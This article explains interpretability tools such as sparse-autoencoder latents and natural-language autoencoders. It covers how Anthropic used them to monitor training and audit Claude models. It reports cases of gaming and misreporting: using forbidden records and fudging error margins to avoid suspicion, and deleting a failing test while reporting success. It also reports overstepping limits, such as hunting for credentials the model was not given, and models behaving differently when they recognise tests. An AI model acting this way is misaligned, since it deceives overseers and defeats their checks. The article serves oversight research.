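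Access to the model's internals made it possible to estimate how the model would behave if it recognised tests less strongly, including when it didn't mention them. In one scenario, the model normally refused to delete incriminating files and said nothing about being tested. With one direction suppressed, it deleted them, which suggests that silent recognition of the test had affected the original answer. But Anthropic acknowledged that the steering may also have damaged the model's reasoning. Anthropic also checked whether the latents predicted natural behaviour, using 1,000 answers from an earlier version. The latents distinguished good answers from bad ones only slightly better than chance, so they account for a small part of the variation.

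Anthropic did not claim to understand the mechanism. The model may pay more attention to its principles when it notices a test, without intending to deceive anyone. None of the latents that changed the most were related to deception or secrecy, but the company called its experiments "far from airtight" and said this result could not rule out deception. Its main practical conclusion was that tests should be more realistic. It added that even a perfect understanding of a model's behaviour in contrived tests would probably not be enough to predict its behaviour in real use.

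### Describing activations in words

Labelling latents is slow, and a dictionary has no latent for many things. Natural-language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, skip the dictionary and turn an activation vector directly into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the two parts. Both are adapted copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer receives an activation vector and writes a description of it. The activation reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. As *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) sets out, training minimises the average of

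‖h − AR(z)‖²

where h is the original vector, z is the verbalizer's description and AR(z) is the reconstruction. The method is therefore like an SAE with sentences in place of the list of latents, and it needs no labelled examples.

A description can allow accurate reconstruction and still be partly false. Suppose a vector is (2, 3), and the reconstructor produces (2, 2.9) from the description "a French text about chess", for a squared error of 0.01. If the verbalizer adds the false detail "written in 1850" and the reconstructor ignores dates, the error is still 0.01, so training gives the verbalizer no reason to leave the date out. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) argues that this problem is part of the training objective itself, so a bigger model would have it too.

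*From Correlation to Cause* notes that the verbalizers' descriptions include verifiably false claims about the text the model was reading, and that the rate of false claims does not fall as training continues. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that as training went on, descriptions became more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also accumulated more unsupported details. Chen proposes having the reconstructor model the whole range of activations that fit a description, and reports that this slowed the growth of invented details while keeping the descriptions useful.

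*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether a monitor could pick out the true description of an activation. The monitor chose correctly in all 320 comparisons when the alternatives described other activations. When the alternatives were fluent descriptions of the same activation with one, two or four false claims, it chose correctly only 56–64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An auditor can therefore trust such a description much more for the general subject than for specific claims.

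*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested the method on tasks closer to an audit, such as finding knowledge the model has but doesn't mention, or noticing when it has fabricated something without saying so. Descriptions improved on every task early in training, but long training could make them worse on some. Giving the verbalizer activations from several layers and tokens helped, and the paper's changes also reduced the number of false claims.

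### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 had already described SAE latents, attribution graphs and a method for describing activations in words as "practical tools" for investigating the model. In 2026 the company used several such tools together on Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, and relied heavily on its activation verbalizer. Anthropic warned that the verbalizer might invent details, but treated a concept that recurred across several tokens as solid evidence. Checking for repetition is a sensible way to filter out random errors, but it helps less when the verbalizer consistently makes the same wrong guess, since neighbouring tokens share the same context.

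The company also used SAE latents to monitor training on a large scale for the first time. It chose latents for worrying concepts, such as deception and cheating on tasks, and flagged transcripts in which at least one was more active than it was on about 99% of a comparison set. Another Claude model grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded those that, for example, only discussed the concept. People then read the most worrying groups.

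In one flagged case, a latent for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched a computer's files for the criteria for its score. A monitor that read the commands would probably have noticed the search. The latents seem to have added more in another case, where a bug left the model without a tool for deleting files it had to delete, so it emptied them instead. This was a valid solution, but a latent for guilt over wrongdoing was active while the model emptied the files, which suggested that training on this case might teach it to ignore restrictions. Anthropic sometimes fixed problems that the monitoring uncovered, but it never trained the model directly against the latents, which could have taught it to evade them.

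Some of the most alarming incidents were visible in plain text. In one, the model had been told not to read certain database records, but came across the answer to its task, apparently by accident. It used the answer, then widened the margin of error so that the result would look, as it put it in its written reasoning, "tight but not implausibly tight". Latents for avoiding suspicion were active at that point, which confirmed what a reader could already see. The latents were more useful for judging whether the first search had been an accident. No worrying latents were active during that search, but this is only weak evidence, because a latent can fail to fire for other reasons.

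In another case, the tools gave different results. The model had to make five failing tests pass without changing any test files. It broke a sixth test, deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. On about 10% of tokens, the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned grading, which the model never wrote about, but no SAE latent for being graded was active. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and suspected that the SAE's dictionary was too small to have learned such a latent. But the model had been told in its instructions that most of its reward came from making the tests pass, so a verbalizer made from the same model might have inferred a grader from the situation. Anthropic did not test whether the supposed thoughts about grading affected what the model did. The deletion was in the transcript, but the verbalizer's descriptions are best treated as a hypothesis about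 why the model deleted the file.

The verbalizer's most distinctive contribution was an estimate of how often the model recognised a test without saying so. After Anthropic removed scenarios that mentioned testing from its automated audits, 7.6% of the model's turns showed signs of recognition, and another 9.4% were unclear. Most of the recognition was unspoken, so a text monitor would have missed it. In transcripts of ordinary coding work at the company, about 0.3% of turns showed signs of recognition (seven of roughly 2,700). The exact rate depends on the verbalizer, which can invent details, and a linear probe for the same thing was noisy and agreed with it only weakly.

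Steering gave another reason for caution about labels. In one session, a latent for "unsafe and risky code" fired while the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it hadn't been given. Suppressing the latent made the model pursue the task by ordinary means. Strengthening it also reduced the searching, contrary to what the label might suggest, because the model then treated the search as dangerous and refused. Emotion vectors also had unexpected effects. Those for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more likely, and frustration made them less likely, apparently by changing how much the model deliberated first.

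Anthropic had trouble explaining how training had produced the bad behaviour. The effects of latents changed during training, so a rise in one latent's activation did not show that the latent had caused the behaviour. In some cases, simply searching the training data for key phrases turned up examples that had rewarded the behaviour.

### Later models

Models' recognition that they are being tested remains hard to interpret. Suppressing it in Mythos Preview modestly increased some misbehaviour, mainly helping users with harmful requests, and had limited effects on deception. According to All Things How's summary of the system card, suppressing it in Claude Opus 4.7 increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in earlier models. Anthropic noted that this needed further work and had not resolved it before release.

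The simplest alternative to these tools, reading what the model writes while it reasons, may be getting less reliable. Anthropic described the reasoning text of Claude Mythos 5 as denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. It also reported that the model did not always mention when it recognised a test or was thinking about how it would be graded. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that when the model took reckless or destructive actions for a user, it was aware that they were transgressive. This finding does not explain why that awareness failed to stop the model.

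*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that the card underestimates the model's recognition of tests. It also objects that most of the AI evaluators belong to the same family as the model, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The second objection also applies to activation verbalizers, since they are copies of the model they describe. The critic claimed only that some of the verdicts are stated more confidently than the methods justify, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

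Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", as the company had in a risk report the month before. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, evaluated Opus 5.5 before release, but studied its effect on AI research. METR's summary does not assess whether the model has particular alignment properties, so it can't confirm that part of Anthropic's judgment.
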